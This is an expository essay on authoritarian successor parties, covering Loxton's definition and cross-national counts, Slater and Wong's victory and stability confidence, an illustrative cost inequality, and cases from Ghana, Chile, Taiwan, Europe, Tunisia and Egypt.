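# Authoritarian successor parties as a way for outgoing rulers to keep influence

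## What authoritarian successor parties are and why giving up power is costly

Ghana's National Democratic Congress (NDC) is an authoritarian successor party, political scientists' term for a party that grows out of a dictatorship and then competes in democratic elections. Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant who had ruled for about a decade at the head of a military-led council, founded it in 1992, after pressure for multiparty elections had forced him to begin a transition. He won the presidency that November with 58.3 percent of the vote, according to civilresistance.info's *Ghana*, which notes that the opposition alleged rigging, while Commonwealth observers validated the result. After he had served two terms, the NDC lost the presidency in 2000, but it won it back in 2008 and kept it in 2012.

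Accounts differ on how much choice Rawlings had in 1992. James Loxton (2016), in *Authoritarian Successor Parties Worldwide*, describes him as a dictator with no option but to open up. *The World Bank Made Me Do It?*, a paper on Ghana's transition, argues that change between 1988 and 1992 came mainly from the top, as a pragmatic response by a regime that was otherwise doing well, although pro-democracy groups also applied real pressure. Either way, Rawlings agreed to hold elections, and entered them with his own party, even though he had no faith in multiparty politics and still controlled the state. Scholars disagree about whether the prospect of such a party makes rulers more willing to give up power, and about how much it harms the democracy that follows.

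### Definition and subtypes

Loxton, a political scientist at the University of Sydney, defines authoritarian successor parties as parties that emerge from authoritarian regimes but operate after a transition to democracy.

An authoritarian successor party operates after a transition to democracy, so the ruling party of an existing dictatorship does not qualify, even if the dictatorship holds somewhat competitive elections. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) ruled for 71 years, but Loxton counts it as a successor party only from the transition of 2000. After that, it had to win votes without the coercion, fraud and massive abuse of state resources that such dictatorships rely on. A successor party that wins an election and then ends democracy no longer qualifies.

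Loxton takes his dates from a dataset that treats Ghana as democratic only from 2001, so the NDC was still the ruling party of an authoritarian regime during Rawlings's two elected terms and became a successor party when it lost power. Others would date the transition earlier. *Government and Politics*, a chapter in a country study of Ghana, says that Rawlings's old council in many respects stayed in power after January 1993, but emphasizes that it now governed under a constitution that guaranteed human rights, independent media and the rule of law. Myanmar's Union Solidarity and Development Party (USDP) raises the same difficulty, since it is a successor party only if the country's opening in the 2010s amounted to a transition to democracy.

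A party can emerge from a dictatorship in two ways. A former ruling party was the dictatorship's official party, as Golkar was under General Suharto in Indonesia. A reactive successor party is a new party that senior figures of the regime create shortly before or after the transition. Hardline supporters of General Augusto Pinochet founded Chile's Independent Democratic Union (UDI) in 1983, during a crisis that they feared would end in democracy, and the NDC belongs to this subtype too. "Senior" here means heads of state, ministers and key members of the security apparatus. Loxton counts only senior figures because a long dictatorship implicates a large part of the population in some way. Guatemala's National Advancement Party does not qualify, since its founder had served the military only as director of the state tourism institute.

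The definition of an authoritarian successor party depends only on the party's origins. It therefore includes parties that celebrate the old regime and parties that disown it, whether they rely on its branch network or on nostalgia.

### How common they are

To count them, Loxton started from the Autocratic Regimes Data Set of Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, which covers countries with at least one million inhabitants in 2009. He took every country that the dataset codes as having become democratic between 1974 and 2010, during the third wave of democratisation. He excluded six countries (including Russia and Zambia) where the new democracy broke down before holding any free and fair election after the year of the transition. That left 65 countries. In 47 of them (72 percent), a successor party won at least 10 percent of the vote in a national election after the transition.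 In 36 (55 percent), such a party went on to win the presidency or the prime minister's office.

Loxton's rules for what counts as a successor party are fairly strict. He leaves out old parties that served a dictatorship for less than ten years, such as Honduras's National Party, because he assumes their earlier history shaped them more. He leaves out parties that regime figures founded more than one election cycle after the transition, because by then their leaders had probably developed their own political identities. He also leaves out parties whose founders had broken with the regime before it ended, such as Mexico's Party of the Democratic Revolution, because many voters would have credited them with bringing about democracy.

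A party counts as having returned to power only if it won the country's highest office in a democratic election after the transition year. The Congolese Party of Labour does not count because it regained power through a civil war in 1997. Indonesia does not count either. Golkar remained a major party there and held cabinet posts in several democratic governments, but it had not won the presidency by 2016. Loxton excludes junior partners because in a system with many parties a small one can enter a coalition with very little support. Chile does count because National Renewal, another party with founders from the regime, won the presidency in 2010. The UDI joined that government's cabinet but had not held the presidency under democracy by 2016.

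Different cut-offs change these figures only slightly. Loxton calls three of the parties he includes borderline: Turkey's Motherland Party, Ferdinand Marcos's party in the Philippines and Brazil's Liberal Front Party. Without them, the number of countries with a prominent successor party falls from 47 to 45 (69 percent), and the number where one returned to office falls from 36 to 35 (54 percent). Brazil still counts among the 45 because it has a second successor party. In Indonesia, Slovakia and Brazil, successor parties sat in cabinet or held the presidency without a direct election, and counting these cases as returns would raise the 36 to 39 (60 percent). *Life after Dictatorship* (2018), the book by Loxton and Mainwaring that followed the working paper, reports that successor parties returned to office in over half of third-wave democracies. In his endorsement of the book, the political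 scientist Lucan Way says three quarters of these democracies have had a prominent successor party. Loxton was still using the same rounded proportions in 2026, when he spoke to Gultasli for *Democratic Backsliding Is Driven More by Populism than Authoritarian Successor Parties*.

We cannot tell from the count whether these parties helped to bring about the transitions, because it includes only countries that democratised. It leaves out dictatorships whose rulers had a strong party and stayed in power.

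### Inheritance and baggage

It is not obvious why people who have just gained the right to vote would vote for these parties. In the same interview, Loxton contrasted the parties with other leftovers of dictatorship, such as constitutions and amnesties, which outgoing rulers can impose and make hard to remove. A party succeeds only if people freely vote for it.

His explanation is authoritarian inheritance, the resources that a party takes over from the dictatorship. He names five, the most basic of which is a brand. Some dictatorships are popular. In a relatively free and fair plebiscite in 1988, 44 percent of Chileans voted to give Pinochet another eight years, and the UDI could present itself to them as a party they already knew. A party may also inherit a territorial organisation. Rawlings's government had set up grassroots defence committees across Ghana, which became important institutional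 bases of the NDC, according to The Loop's *The democratic hopes of Ghana’s Jerry John Rawlings*. Critics had noticed this possibility beforehand. In a June 1991 statement quoted by Refworld, the Ghana Bar Association called the committees "the direct political organs" of Rawlings's council.

Clientelistic networks, in which voters get material help in return for their support, can pass to a party in much the same way. Under Pinochet, mayors appointed by the military distributed handouts in urban shantytowns. Many of them later joined the UDI and brought their supporters with them. Parties can also inherit money. Taiwan's Kuomintang (KMT) owned hundreds of properties and businesses, making it the sixth largest conglomerate on the island and giving it ample campaign funds. Loxton is less sure of the last item, cohesion. People who have fought on the same side in a violent conflict may be slower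 to desert each other, which may help to explain why El Salvador's Nationalist Republican Alliance (ARENA), whose founder came out of military intelligence, avoided the splits that destroy many new parties. A dictator's personal authority can also hold a party together, but usually not for long. The party of Hugo Banzer, a former military ruler of Bolivia, collapsed after his death in 2002.

Not every party inherits all five. Loxton reports Herbert Kitschelt and Matthew Singer's finding that former ruling parties of regimes that lasted at least ten years tend to inherit large organisations, and that reactive parties are less likely to. An inheritance can also weaken over time, for instance when a party's brand rests on having protected the country from a threat that younger voters never experienced.

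The same past also burdens these parties with liabilities, known as authoritarian baggage. For virtually every dictatorship, these include killings, torture and political imprisonment, and a bad record in government adds to them. The military regimes of Greece (1967–1974) and Argentina (1976–1983) each lost a war, and Argentina's also presided over hyperinflation and a shrinking economy. The outgoing rulers in both countries did not found a national party because they knew it would have no chance. Argentina had local exceptions, such as the province of Tucumán, where voters elected General Antonio Bussi governor. He had brutally put down a guerrilla insurrection there under the military regime.

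Most parties start with some of each. According to The Loop, Rawlings's admirers thank him for saving Ghana from economic ruin in the 1980s. Graphic Online's *Former President Jerry John Rawlings* describes him as revered by some Ghanaians and abhorred by others. Some parties handle this mixture by claiming one part of their past and rejecting another. Panama's Democratic Revolutionary Party embraced the memory of Omar Torrijos, the popular dictator who founded it, and put all the blame on his successor, Manuel Noriega.

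A successor party therefore seems less available to some rulers than to others. A ruler who has wrecked the economy or lost a war leaves a party little that would win votes. This is a problem because the rulers a country most wants to be rid of may have the least to gain from a party.

### What a ruler loses by leaving

The exit cost is what a ruler expects to lose by giving up power. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave an early and simple account of why it matters in *Polyarchy* (1971), where he asked when a government that does not allow open opposition will start to allow it. He answered with three axioms. A government is more likely to tolerate an opposition as the expected costs of toleration fall, and as the expected costs of suppression rise. Hence the more the costs of suppression exceed the costs of toleration, the greater the chance of a competitive regime.

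People often shorten this to a rule that rulers concede when repression costs them more than toleration. In Dahl's own version, these costs affect how likely a government is to give way, but there is no fixed point at which it does. One can still write the idea as an inequality and ask which side a particular ruler falls on.

Protest, strikes and foreign sanctions push a government towards democracy by raising the costs of suppressing the opposition, while guarantees for the rulers do so by lowering the costs of tolerating it. Dahl called the desirable condition mutual security, in which low costs of toleration keep the government secure and high costs of suppression keep the opposition secure. He also saw that fear can reinforce itself, because the sharper the conflict between the two, the higher the costs of toleration for each and the harder each will try to shut the other out. An opposition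 that promises to jail the whole cabinet may therefore prolong the dictatorship, even if the demand is just.

Dahl's axioms need some adjusting to fit the problem of giving up power, because a ruler can tolerate an opposition without handing over power. Rawlings tolerated one in 1992 and stayed president for eight more years. For a ruler weighing free elections, the cost of toleration depends on how likely he is to lose them and what happens to him if he does, and a party might help with either. These are expected costs, so they depend on what the ruler believes, and he may be wrong. Dahl also speaks of "a government" as if it were a single person, but a young party official who can stand for parliament has much less to lose than an officer who ran an interrogation centre, and the officer may be in a better position to stop the transition.

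Dahl's incumbents fear that newcomers will displace both their goals and themselves. With the cases that Loxton collects one can be more specific.

The most obvious loss is office, but that loss need not be permanent. Since 1974, at least six former dictators, including Banzer, have won back the presidency as leaders of successor parties. But the new regime can keep former dictators out of office. Marcos Pérez Jiménez, the Venezuelan dictator overthrown in 1958, won a Senate seat from exile in 1968. The authorities kept him from taking it, and the main parties then amended the constitution so that he could not run for president in 1973.

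Anyone who gave or carried out criminal orders risks prison once the regime gives up power. Efraín Ríos Montt ruled Guatemala in 1982 and 1983, during a campaign of mass killing, and later founded a successor party. As a congressman he was immune from prosecution. After the party did badly in the 2011 election, he lost his seat and with it his immunity. A court found him guilty of genocide in 2013, though the Constitutional Court soon overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

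Some rulers also lose their lives. A firing squad executed Nicolae Ceaușescu of Romania in December 1989, but the organisation that Loxton codes as the successor to his Communist Party kept power through the 1990 election. A party can evidently protect the people who inherit it without protecting the ruler who built it.

Outgoing rulers also risk losing their wealth, particularly if they gained it through office, because a new government can investigate how they got rich. When Panama's successor party returned to power in 1994, four years after the American invasion that toppled Noriega, its president soon pardoned hundreds of former officials for crimes ranging from corruption to murder.

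Outgoing rulers also stand to lose influence over policy, which some of them may care about more than their own comfort. Jaime Guzmán, the UDI's founder, was the main architect of Chile's 1980 constitution, which provided for appointed senators and gave the military a tutelary role. A year before the 1988 plebiscite, he boasted that his party was almost alone in not wanting to change it.

A successor party might reduce all, some or none of these losses, and scholars disagree about how much it matters. Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue that rulers who expect their party to do well in free elections give up dictatorship more readily, because they can concede democracy without necessarily losing office. Others see the party chiefly as a way for the old order to survive, shielding its people from trial and its undemocratic institutions from reform. A third view is that other guarantees, such as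 pacts, amnesties and the army's continuing power, persuade rulers to go, and that a party adds little to them.

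## The case that a party makes it safer to leave

The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued that party officials cling to power harder than military officers do because, like democratic politicians, they simply want to hold office. In an early essay, Slater and Wong accept that party officials want office but draw a different conclusion. A military government that democratises leaves office by definition, whereas a ruling party only has to hold free and fair elections, which it may win. People who mainly want office therefore have less to fear from democracy if voters like their party.

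*The Strength to Concede* (2013) argues that a ruling party's purpose is to keep ruling, not necessarily to remain authoritarian. When its leaders concede free elections, they give up a certain victory for a likely one.

Under many theories of democratisation, dictators give way only when they face an imminent threat of violent overthrow. Slater and Wong argue that although weak regimes sometimes concede, very strong ones do too. Their main example is Taiwan, where the KMT conceded, in a line quoted in Democracy Paradox's *The Democratization of Taiwan* (2022), because there was "no real threat to the party's political dominance", even under full democracy. According to the political scientist Michael Miller, as reported in Democracy Paradox's *Democratization Through Strength* (2022), democratisation is most likely when it shifts power least, either because leaders are already weak or because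 they expect to be strong afterwards.

Slater and Wong extended the idea beyond Asia in *Authoritarian-Led Democratization* (2020), written with Rachel Beatty Riedl, who studies African party systems, and Daniel Ziblatt, a historian of European democracy. It argues that rulers in several regions and periods led democratisation themselves and expected to stay strong under it. Wright and Escribà-Folch's *Authoritarian Institutions and Regime Survival* (2011) makes the related argument that a party set up to contain a dictator's rivals can end up destabilising the dictator, because it gives the elite a way to protect its interests in a later democracy.

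### Victory confidence and stability confidence

Slater and Wong's *From Development to Democracy* (2022) compares twelve countries in East and Southeast Asia, six of which democratised. It names two beliefs that make rulers willing to concede, which Denney's review of the book defines. Victory confidence is a regime's belief that it can keep power through elections, and stability confidence is its belief that democratisation will not lead to social instability.

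Victory confidence comes mostly from a good record in government. A party that has governed through decades of growth can campaign on it, and growth also creates a middle class that tends to prefer such a party to untested challengers. Slater and Wong argue that in good times the only serious threat to the party's popularity is that it is undemocratic, which its leaders can fix by holding free elections. But they also say that a party may expect a very large majority partly because the dictatorship drew the electoral districts in its favour. Some of its confidence may therefore rest on unfair rules that it expects to outlast the dictatorship.

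Stability confidence is the rulers' expectation that the country will remain stable under democracy, whoever wins. In *Dictating democratisation*, a review of the book, Gammon (2023) explains that rulers who have reduced poverty, built some social protection and repressed the left need not worry that democracy will bring an uncontrollable fight over wealth. A regime might have one kind of confidence without the other, for example if its leaders expect to win the first election but fear years of riots and strikes.

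Slater and Wong argue that China's Communist Party was too weak to concede in 1989, and that its leaders turned to violence for that reason. In their account, market reform had not yet spread prosperity widely, the elite still remembered the upheavals under Mao, and the party was fragmented. Their argument reverses the usual assumption that a weaker dictatorship is closer to democracy.

The theory may apply to Japan even though the United States imposed democracy there after the Second World War. Japan's conservatives could have restored authoritarian rule once the occupation ended, much as South Korea's rulers did in the 1950s and 1960s. *From Development to Democracy* argues that the Japanese conservatives kept democracy because their parties were strong within it, and Hanelt (2023) finds this persuasive in a review of the book.

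"Victory" can include outcomes short of winning the highest office. Golkar's leaders, for instance, settled for cabinet posts. In a lecture reported in TecScience's *Why Some Democracies Emerge When Power is Not at Risk*, Slater suggested that Mexico's PRI could accept losing the presidency in 2000 because it still dominated most states and municipalities, and its leaders thought they could coexist with an opposition president. This broad definition extends the theory to more cases but makes it harder to test, because almost any party with some local strength might count as confident.

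### The bittersweet spot

A regime confident of winning free elections still has no reason to hold them if it can comfortably rule without them. Slater and Wong therefore think rulers are most likely to concede in what they call the bittersweet spot, when something has shown them that their power is past its peak but their party is still well ahead of its rivals.

The warning can take four forms. An electoral shock is the clearest, since even an unfair election measures what voters prefer. The electoral dominance of the ruling parties in Taiwan and South Korea had begun to wane in the early 1980s. Economic shocks are more ambiguous, because a government can blame them on world markets. Protests are a clearer warning when they unite several social classes and challenge the party's right to rule, and when the protesters speak for the nation. The fourth form is a foreign patron's threat to withdraw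 its support.

Rulers need reassuring signals as well as ominous ones. Denney describes ominous signals as signs that repression is failing, and reassuring ones as signs that democracy would not be a disaster. Even with both, someone still has to decide to democratize. Slater and Wong attribute that decision to a few people at the top, such as Chiang Ching-kuo in Taiwan, Roh Tae-woo in South Korea and B.J. Habibie in Indonesia, and do not claim that most party members must gain from the change.

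Malaysia shows what can happen to a party whose leaders let the moment pass. In 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, Prime Minister Mahathir Mohamad sacked and prosecuted his finance minister, Anwar Ibrahim, and repressed the reform movement that followed. His party, UMNO, governed for another twenty years, while gerrymandering concealed its falling popularity, until its coalition lost a national election for the first time in 2018. After another heavy defeat in 2022, UMNO became a junior partner in a government led by Anwar. Slater and Wong call such cases "embittered" and include Hong Kong and Cambodia among them.

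Slater and Wong call Singapore, China and Vietnam "candidates" because these regimes might still concede from strength. Singapore's People's Action Party (PAP) should be the easiest to persuade, since it has an outstanding record of development and regular elections that measure its support. In their early essay, Slater and Wong thought it was in the ideal position after its mild losses in 2011. But its leaders did not democratise after that election, or after a worse result in 2020, and the party's vote rose again in 2025. China's leaders, by contrast, repress dissent so thoroughly that they get no reliable information about their own popularity, according to Gammon's summary of the book.

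The theory is hard to test against cases like Singapore because Slater and Wong do not say in advance how bad a warning must be. When a strong regime refuses to concede, one can always say that the warning was too mild. They reasonably treat their argument as probabilistic, but this means that a handful of Asian cases cannot settle it.

Gammon, by contrast, suspects that some country experts will think the book overstates how much choice these rulers had once protest grew. Even in Taiwan and South Korea, the alternative to reform was a campaign of repression that might have caused more unrest. He says observers looking at the same facts can ask whether the regimes chose reform or were forced into it.

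### A ruler's choice as an inequality

Slater and Wong make their case in words, through history. An inequality can show how the parts fit together. What follows is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A ruler gives up dictatorship if

w·B − (1 − w)·c > (1 − p)·R − p·C

The left side is the value of leaving. The ruler's party wins the free election with probability w, and governing as a democrat is then worth B to the ruler. If the party loses, it goes into opposition and the ruler loses c. The right side is the value of staying. With probability p, someone overthrows the ruler, who loses C. Otherwise the ruler keeps the full benefits of dictatorship, R.

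Suppose R is 100 and C is 200, since an overthrown dictator may lose his freedom or his life. Let B be 80, a little less than R, because an elected government has to put up with courts and a free press. Let c be 10 and p be 20 percent. Staying is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40, and leaving is worth 80w − 10(1 − w) = 90w − 10. The ruler leaves if 90w is greater than 50, so the party needs more than about a 56 percent chance of winning.

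If the chance of overthrow rises to 30 percent, staying is worth only 10 and the threshold falls to 22 percent. A moderate increase in danger can therefore make rulers accept an election they will probably lose. Harsher punishment makes them less willing to accept one. With the chance of overthrow back at 20 percent, raising the loss in opposition from 10 to 50 raises the threshold to 69 percent.

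Suppose that the ruler has no party. He cannot win the election, so w is zero, and he has nobody in parliament to defend him, so the loss in opposition is 50. Leaving is therefore worth −50, and staying is worth more than that unless the chance of overthrow is above 50 percent. In this example, a ruler with a popular party might leave when the chance is only 20 percent.

The calculation also produces the bittersweet spot when the danger and the party's prospects change together. The table follows a regime in decline, with R, C, B and c at their original values.

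| Moment | Chance of overthrow | Party's chance of winning | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At its peak | 5% | 90% | 85 | 71 | Stay |
| After a warning | 20% | 70% | 40 | 53 | Leave |
| After a long decline | 30% | 15% | 10 | 3.5 | Stay |
| Near collapse | 40% | 5% | −20 | −5.5 | Leave |

At its peak, the regime has an excellent party but no reason to use it. After the warning, conceding is the better choice. If the ruler waits too long, the party's chances fall faster than the danger rises, and he does better to fight on. Near collapse he concedes again, but from weakness. If he expects harsh punishment, with c at 50, leaving near collapse is worth −43.5, so he stays even then. Slater and Wong described something like this in their early essay. They said a party that waits too long must either accept defeat or turn to repression, and named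 Syria under the Ba'ath party and Zimbabwe under ZANU as regimes that had chosen repression.

This form also makes Gammon's question about jumping and being pushed easier to handle. Protest raises p, a popular party raises w, and the same decision can require both.

The inequality has no separate term for stability confidence, but fear of disorder would lower B, the value of governing under democracy. If B falls from 80 to 60, the threshold in the original example rises from 56 to 71 percent. Rulers can also misjudge w. Myanmar's generals overestimated how well their party would do in free elections, and they later took power back. Hanelt uses the book's phrase "reversible experimentation" for this. Some rulers may concede partly because they believe they can reverse the decision, which the inequality leaves out.

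A published model gives reason to doubt that popularity matters as much as the example suggests. *Preemptive multipartism and democratic transitions* (Skigin and Pérez-Liñán, 2025) models rulers and an opposition who both want seats in the legislature and know everything about each other's position. The rulers can either allow a free election, or use repression and grant the opposition just enough seats that a revolt isn't worth its cost. When these concessions are needed to prevent a revolt, the rulers choose the free election if repression costs them more than a revolt would cost the opposition.

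Suppose the opposition would win 40 percent of the seats in a free election, and a revolt would hurt it as much as losing 30 percent. The rulers can then keep it quiet by granting it 10 percent. If repression hurts the rulers as much as losing 20 percent, dictatorship leaves them with the equivalent of 70 percent and a free election with 60, so they stay. If repression hurts them as much as losing 35 percent, dictatorship leaves them with 55 and they allow the election. Now suppose the ruling party is more popular, so the opposition would win only 30 percent. The rulers do 10 points better in a free election, but also 10 points better under dictatorship because they no longer need to grant the opposition any seats, so their choice does not change.

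Popularity starts to matter in this model when the opposition is so small that it would not revolt even if it got nothing. Further gains in popularity then make a free election more attractive without making dictatorship easier to maintain. This resembles Slater and Wong's description of a very strong party. But when a regime faces a serious opposition, a strong party can make it easier to stay in power as well as safer to give it up.

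Skigin and Pérez-Liñán also find that rulers can end up with democracy without expecting to win. Each round of concessions reduces what they get from dictatorship, so they have less to defend in the next round. This lowers R in the inequality above. If R drops from 100 to 70 and p stays at 20 percent, the party needs only a 29 percent chance of winning.

### Why some ruling parties refuse to compete

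Slater has since put more weight on ideology and on the will to use violence. *The Authoritarian Origins of the Third Wave* (Slater 2025) argues that the third wave began with the exhaustion of large-scale repression by right-wing dictatorships, rather than with a rise in popular liberal resistance, and that the Soviet bloc also lost the will to repress from the mid-1980s. In Dahl's terms, this explanation relies more on the rising cost of suppression than on the falling cost of toleration.

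In a 2026 Democracy Paradox interview, *Dan Slater Says Authoritarian Ideologies Still Matter*, Slater said the main reason Taiwan, South Korea and Indonesia became democracies was that the communist threat had waned. Anticommunist rulers had justified dictatorship by pointing to a danger that could pass, while left-wing regimes justified theirs by a project of social transformation that was never finished. He also thinks left-wing regimes were more committed to the idea that only one group should rule. He contrasted Botswana and Mozambique, whose long-dominant parties both recently suffered electoral shocks. Botswana's party accepted the result, while the authorities in Mozambique cracked down. The comparison is uneven, since many scholars already counted Botswana as a democracy.

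A ruler who regards competition itself as wrong gets little from winning a free election, so B is low. If B is 40 in the original example, even a party certain to win only makes leaving as good as staying, so a strong party would not persuade such a ruler. Taiwan complicates the argument because, as Slater acknowledges, the KMT was itself organised on Leninist lines. Still, if he is right about ideology, the Asian successes may be weaker evidence about successor parties in general than the 2022 book suggests, because their rulers had strong parties but also a reason for dictatorship that was disappearing.

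### Conservative parties in Europe

A party may also make a coup less likely after the old elite gives up power, because landowners, officers and officials who expect to win elections have less reason to support one. Ziblatt makes this case in *Conservative Parties and the Birth of Democracy*, a history of how European countries moved from restricted to mass suffrage. Most of the conservative parties he studies are not authoritarian successor parties in Loxton's sense, since they grew up under narrow electorates rather than inside modern dictatorships, but they too represented people who stood to lose from democracy.

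In Harvard Gazette's *The rocky road to democracy* (2017), Ziblatt describes reading the 1860s papers of Lord Salisbury, later a Conservative prime minister of Britain, and finding him terrified that working-class votes would ruin him and his peers. By the 1880s Salisbury still disliked democracy in principle, but he was working with party agents who studied the electorate closely, and his party had a mass organisation. Ziblatt says this machinery turned him into a "reluctant democrat".

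The Conservatives built their network of social clubs and local activists before most working-class men could vote. They attracted many of these men with appeals to nation and religion, and dominated elections in the two decades after the franchise reform of 1884. According to Harvard Magazine's *Review of Daniel Ziblatt* (2017), Ziblatt also looks at the market for government bonds, on the assumption that prices swing more when wealthy people doubt that the regime will survive. Prices swung unusually widely around the First Reform Act in the 1830s and hardly moved at the Second and Third. This evidence is suggestive, but it measures the fears of investors rather than party leaders, and Salisbury was still afraid at the time of the Second Reform Act in 1867.

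Germany's conservatives had less need of a party that could win elections. All men could vote for the national parliament after unification, but the conservatives kept power through electoral manipulation and tiered voting systems that gave more weight to the wealthy. When they tried to organise in the 1880s and 1890s, they already faced a well-organised Social Democratic Party. They relied for votes on outside groups, including the Agrarian League and antisemitic activists, who in the 1890s got a denunciation of Jewish "influence" into the party platform. Ziblatt argues that the right remained fragmented after the monarchy fell in 1918, and that this helped make the Nazis' rise possible.

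Sweden and Spain show a similar contrast. Swedish conservatives founded a national electoral organisation in 1904, and a conservative government soon afterwards introduced votes for all men and proportional representation, which protected conservatives from electoral collapse. In Spain, conservative and liberal politicians had alternated in office through elections fixed by local bosses. When the monarchy fell in 1931, the right had no established mass party. A large Catholic party formed quickly and entered government, but its commitment to the republic was doubtful, and in 1936 much of the right backed a military rising.

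Slater and Wong think that a close connection to a strong state gives a ruling party the resources to compete. This is in some tension with Ziblatt's view that the German conservatives' ability to rig elections left them with little reason to learn how to win fair ones. Both could be right if the effect of a strong state depends on whether leaders used it to build support among ordinary voters, as the KMT did, or to make such support unnecessary.

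Ziblatt's comparisons also don't rule out other explanations. The countries where democracy survived were mostly richer than those where it broke down. Germany is an exception, which makes it a good comparison with Britain, but wealth could explain much of the difference between Sweden and Spain. The Catholic Church opposed liberal democracy in several southern countries, and some Spanish clergy helped Franco.

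Even the British Conservatives were not always loyal to democracy. Before the First World War, as a Liberal government pushed through self-government for Ireland, their leader Andrew Bonar Law said he could imagine "no length of resistance" that he would not support. His party had by then lost three general elections in a row. According to Harvard Magazine, the party eventually held back because of its experience within the system, though the outbreak of war also gave both sides a reason to stop. A party may keep old elites loyal to democracy mainly while they think they have a reasonable chance of winning again.

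### Tunisia and Egypt

The 2011 uprisings are a more recent comparison. Tunisia's dictator, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, fled in January, and Egypt's Hosni Mubarak resigned in February. Courts in both countries dissolved the old ruling party within months. Neither man left because a party offered him a future, so the comparison is only about what the old elite did next.

In Tunisia, Beji Caid Essebsi founded Nidaa Tounes in 2012. He had been interior minister under the country's first president and speaker of parliament under Ben Ali. His party brought together former members of the old ruling party with secular liberals and trade unionists who feared the Islamist party Ennahda, which then led the government. In 2014 the constituent assembly narrowly rejected a clause that would have barred Ben Ali's senior officials from standing for election. Nidaa Tounes won the most seats that autumn, and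 Essebsi won the presidency. He then brought Ennahda into a coalition.

Egypt's old elite had no comparable party. Islamists won about 70 percent of the seats in the lower house elected in 2011–12, while small parties of former regime politicians won few. Ahmed Shafik, Mubarak's last prime minister, took 48 percent in the 2012 presidential run-off, so a candidate of the old order could attract many voters. But he stood as an individual, and no strong party in parliament could organise those voters after he lost. The courts dissolved the lower house in June 2012. A year later, after mass protests, the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, and many people from the old establishment welcomed the coup.

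This fits Ziblatt's argument, but the two countries differed in other ways. Egypt's army had governed or stood behind the government since 1952 and owned large businesses. Tunisia's army was small and had mostly stayed out of politics. Tunisia also had a powerful trade union federation, which helped broker a deal between Ennahda and its opponents in 2013, before Nidaa Tounes had won anything. The prospect of winning the next election probably made that deal easier for the old elite to accept, but it is hard to say how much.

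Nidaa Tounes began to split soon after its victory, partly over the influence of Essebsi's son, and it won only three seats in 2019, a few months after Essebsi died. Kais Saied, a law professor with no party, won the presidency that year. In July 2021 he dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament. He later dissolved parliament, brought in a constitution that concentrated power in the presidency, and won a second term in 2024 after the authorities had jailed or excluded most serious rivals. Those jailed included Ennahda's leader, Rached Ghannouchi, and Abir Moussi, who led a party openly loyal to the Ben Ali era. *Global Challenges to Democracy*, a comparative volume on democratic backsliding, lists Tunisia among the former regional showcases where democracy has eroded significantly.

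Saied's takeover shows how little protection a successor party gives once it has fallen apart. He came from outside Tunisia's old ruling party, so the takeover does not show that the country's former elites sabotaged democracy. The British Conservatives, in Ziblatt's account, had decades to build an organisation that could outlive its leaders, whereas Nidaa Tounes had seven years and depended heavily on one man in his eighties and nineties.

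## The case that the party preserves the old order

If voters like an outgoing ruler's party and it wins fairly, the assurance that makes him willing to leave may harm nobody else. But he can also get this assurance from an electoral law that inflates his party's seats, from judges he appointed, or from a ban on prosecuting his officers, all of which harm other people. Scholars who see the party chiefly as a way for the old order to survive think that rulers usually want such protections too, and that their parties defend them for decades.

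### Constitutions written by the outgoing regime

The political scientists Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo make the broadest version of this argument in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018), using data on transitions around the world since 1800. By their count, more than two thirds of the countries that democratised after the Second World War did so under a constitution that the outgoing regime had written. These constitutions favour the old elite. They may set up a voting system that suits its candidates, reserve some legislative seats for appointees, or give former officials legal immunity. A constitutional court full of the old regime's judges can strike down new laws. If amendments need a supermajority, all of these protections are hard to remove.

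In Albertus and Menaldo's account, two groups want these protections. Former rulers and officers want to stay out of prison, while landowners and industrialists want low taxes and safe property. The rich may even favour a transition if they fear the dictator, who can seize a business as easily as a revolutionary government can. Albertus and Menaldo find that democracies that inherit an authoritarian constitution redistribute less than those that begin with their own. Ordinary citizens may therefore gain less than they expected from the end of a dictatorship if the old regime wrote the constitution.

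It is hard to know how much of this the constitution causes, because an elite strong enough to write it might have kept taxes low without it. Countries that later overhaul their constitutions provide better evidence, and Albertus and Menaldo argue that they become more egalitarian. But overhauls tend to come after the old regime's leaders have died or lost influence, which could by itself raise social spending.

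Albertus and Menaldo examine two cases in detail, Sweden and Chile. Ziblatt treats Sweden as a success because its conservatives had a party that made democracy tolerable to them. Albertus and Menaldo emphasise the concessions to the old elite, including an upper house that wealthy voters dominated until the reforms at the end of the First World War. Both descriptions can be true, and Sweden later became one of the most equal societies in the world, so such concessions need not be permanent.

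The electoral system that Pinochet's regime left in Chile could help parties on the second-place ticket. Each district elected two legislators, and the leading ticket won both seats only if it got at least twice as many votes as the runner-up. In a 1989 Senate race described by Loxton, the two candidates on the leading ticket won 31.3 and 30.6 percent, while Guzmán, the UDI's founder, won 17.2 percent. The leading ticket's combined 61.9 percent was not quite double the total for Guzmán's ticket, so he took the second seat instead of the candidate with 30.6 percent. Chile kept the system until 2015, but Loxton notes that its overall effect was smaller than critics sometimes claim.

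A regime can write constitutional protections for itself without having a party. But when amending the constitution takes a supermajority, a successor party can block changes with a large enough minority in the legislature. In Chile, the UDI opposed changes to Pinochet's constitution long after he had left office. In Brazil, the two parties that grew out of the military regime supported the armed forces' privileges more than any other major party did.

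### Miller's study of 84 ruling parties

In *Don't Call It a Comeback*, Miller (2019) tracked 84 autocratic ruling parties through 2015. He counts 41 transitions since 1940 after which the ruling party survived and won power under democracy, including those in Mexico, Taiwan, Bulgaria and Ghana.

Miller finds that authoritarian successor parties succeed by keeping the advantages they had as rulers. The successful ones had broad programmatic experience, strong organisations and policies that had worked. They also did better where democratic institutions put new parties and politicians at a disadvantage. Earlier work on eastern Europe had stressed reinvention. The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse argued in 2002 that ex-communist parties did well if they changed their names and symbols, denounced the old regime's crimes and promoted new leaders.

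Some of these advantages are fair, because voters have good reason to support a party whose policies worked. An advantage is less fair if the party built its organisation with public money while its rivals were illegal, or if the electoral rules keep newcomers out.

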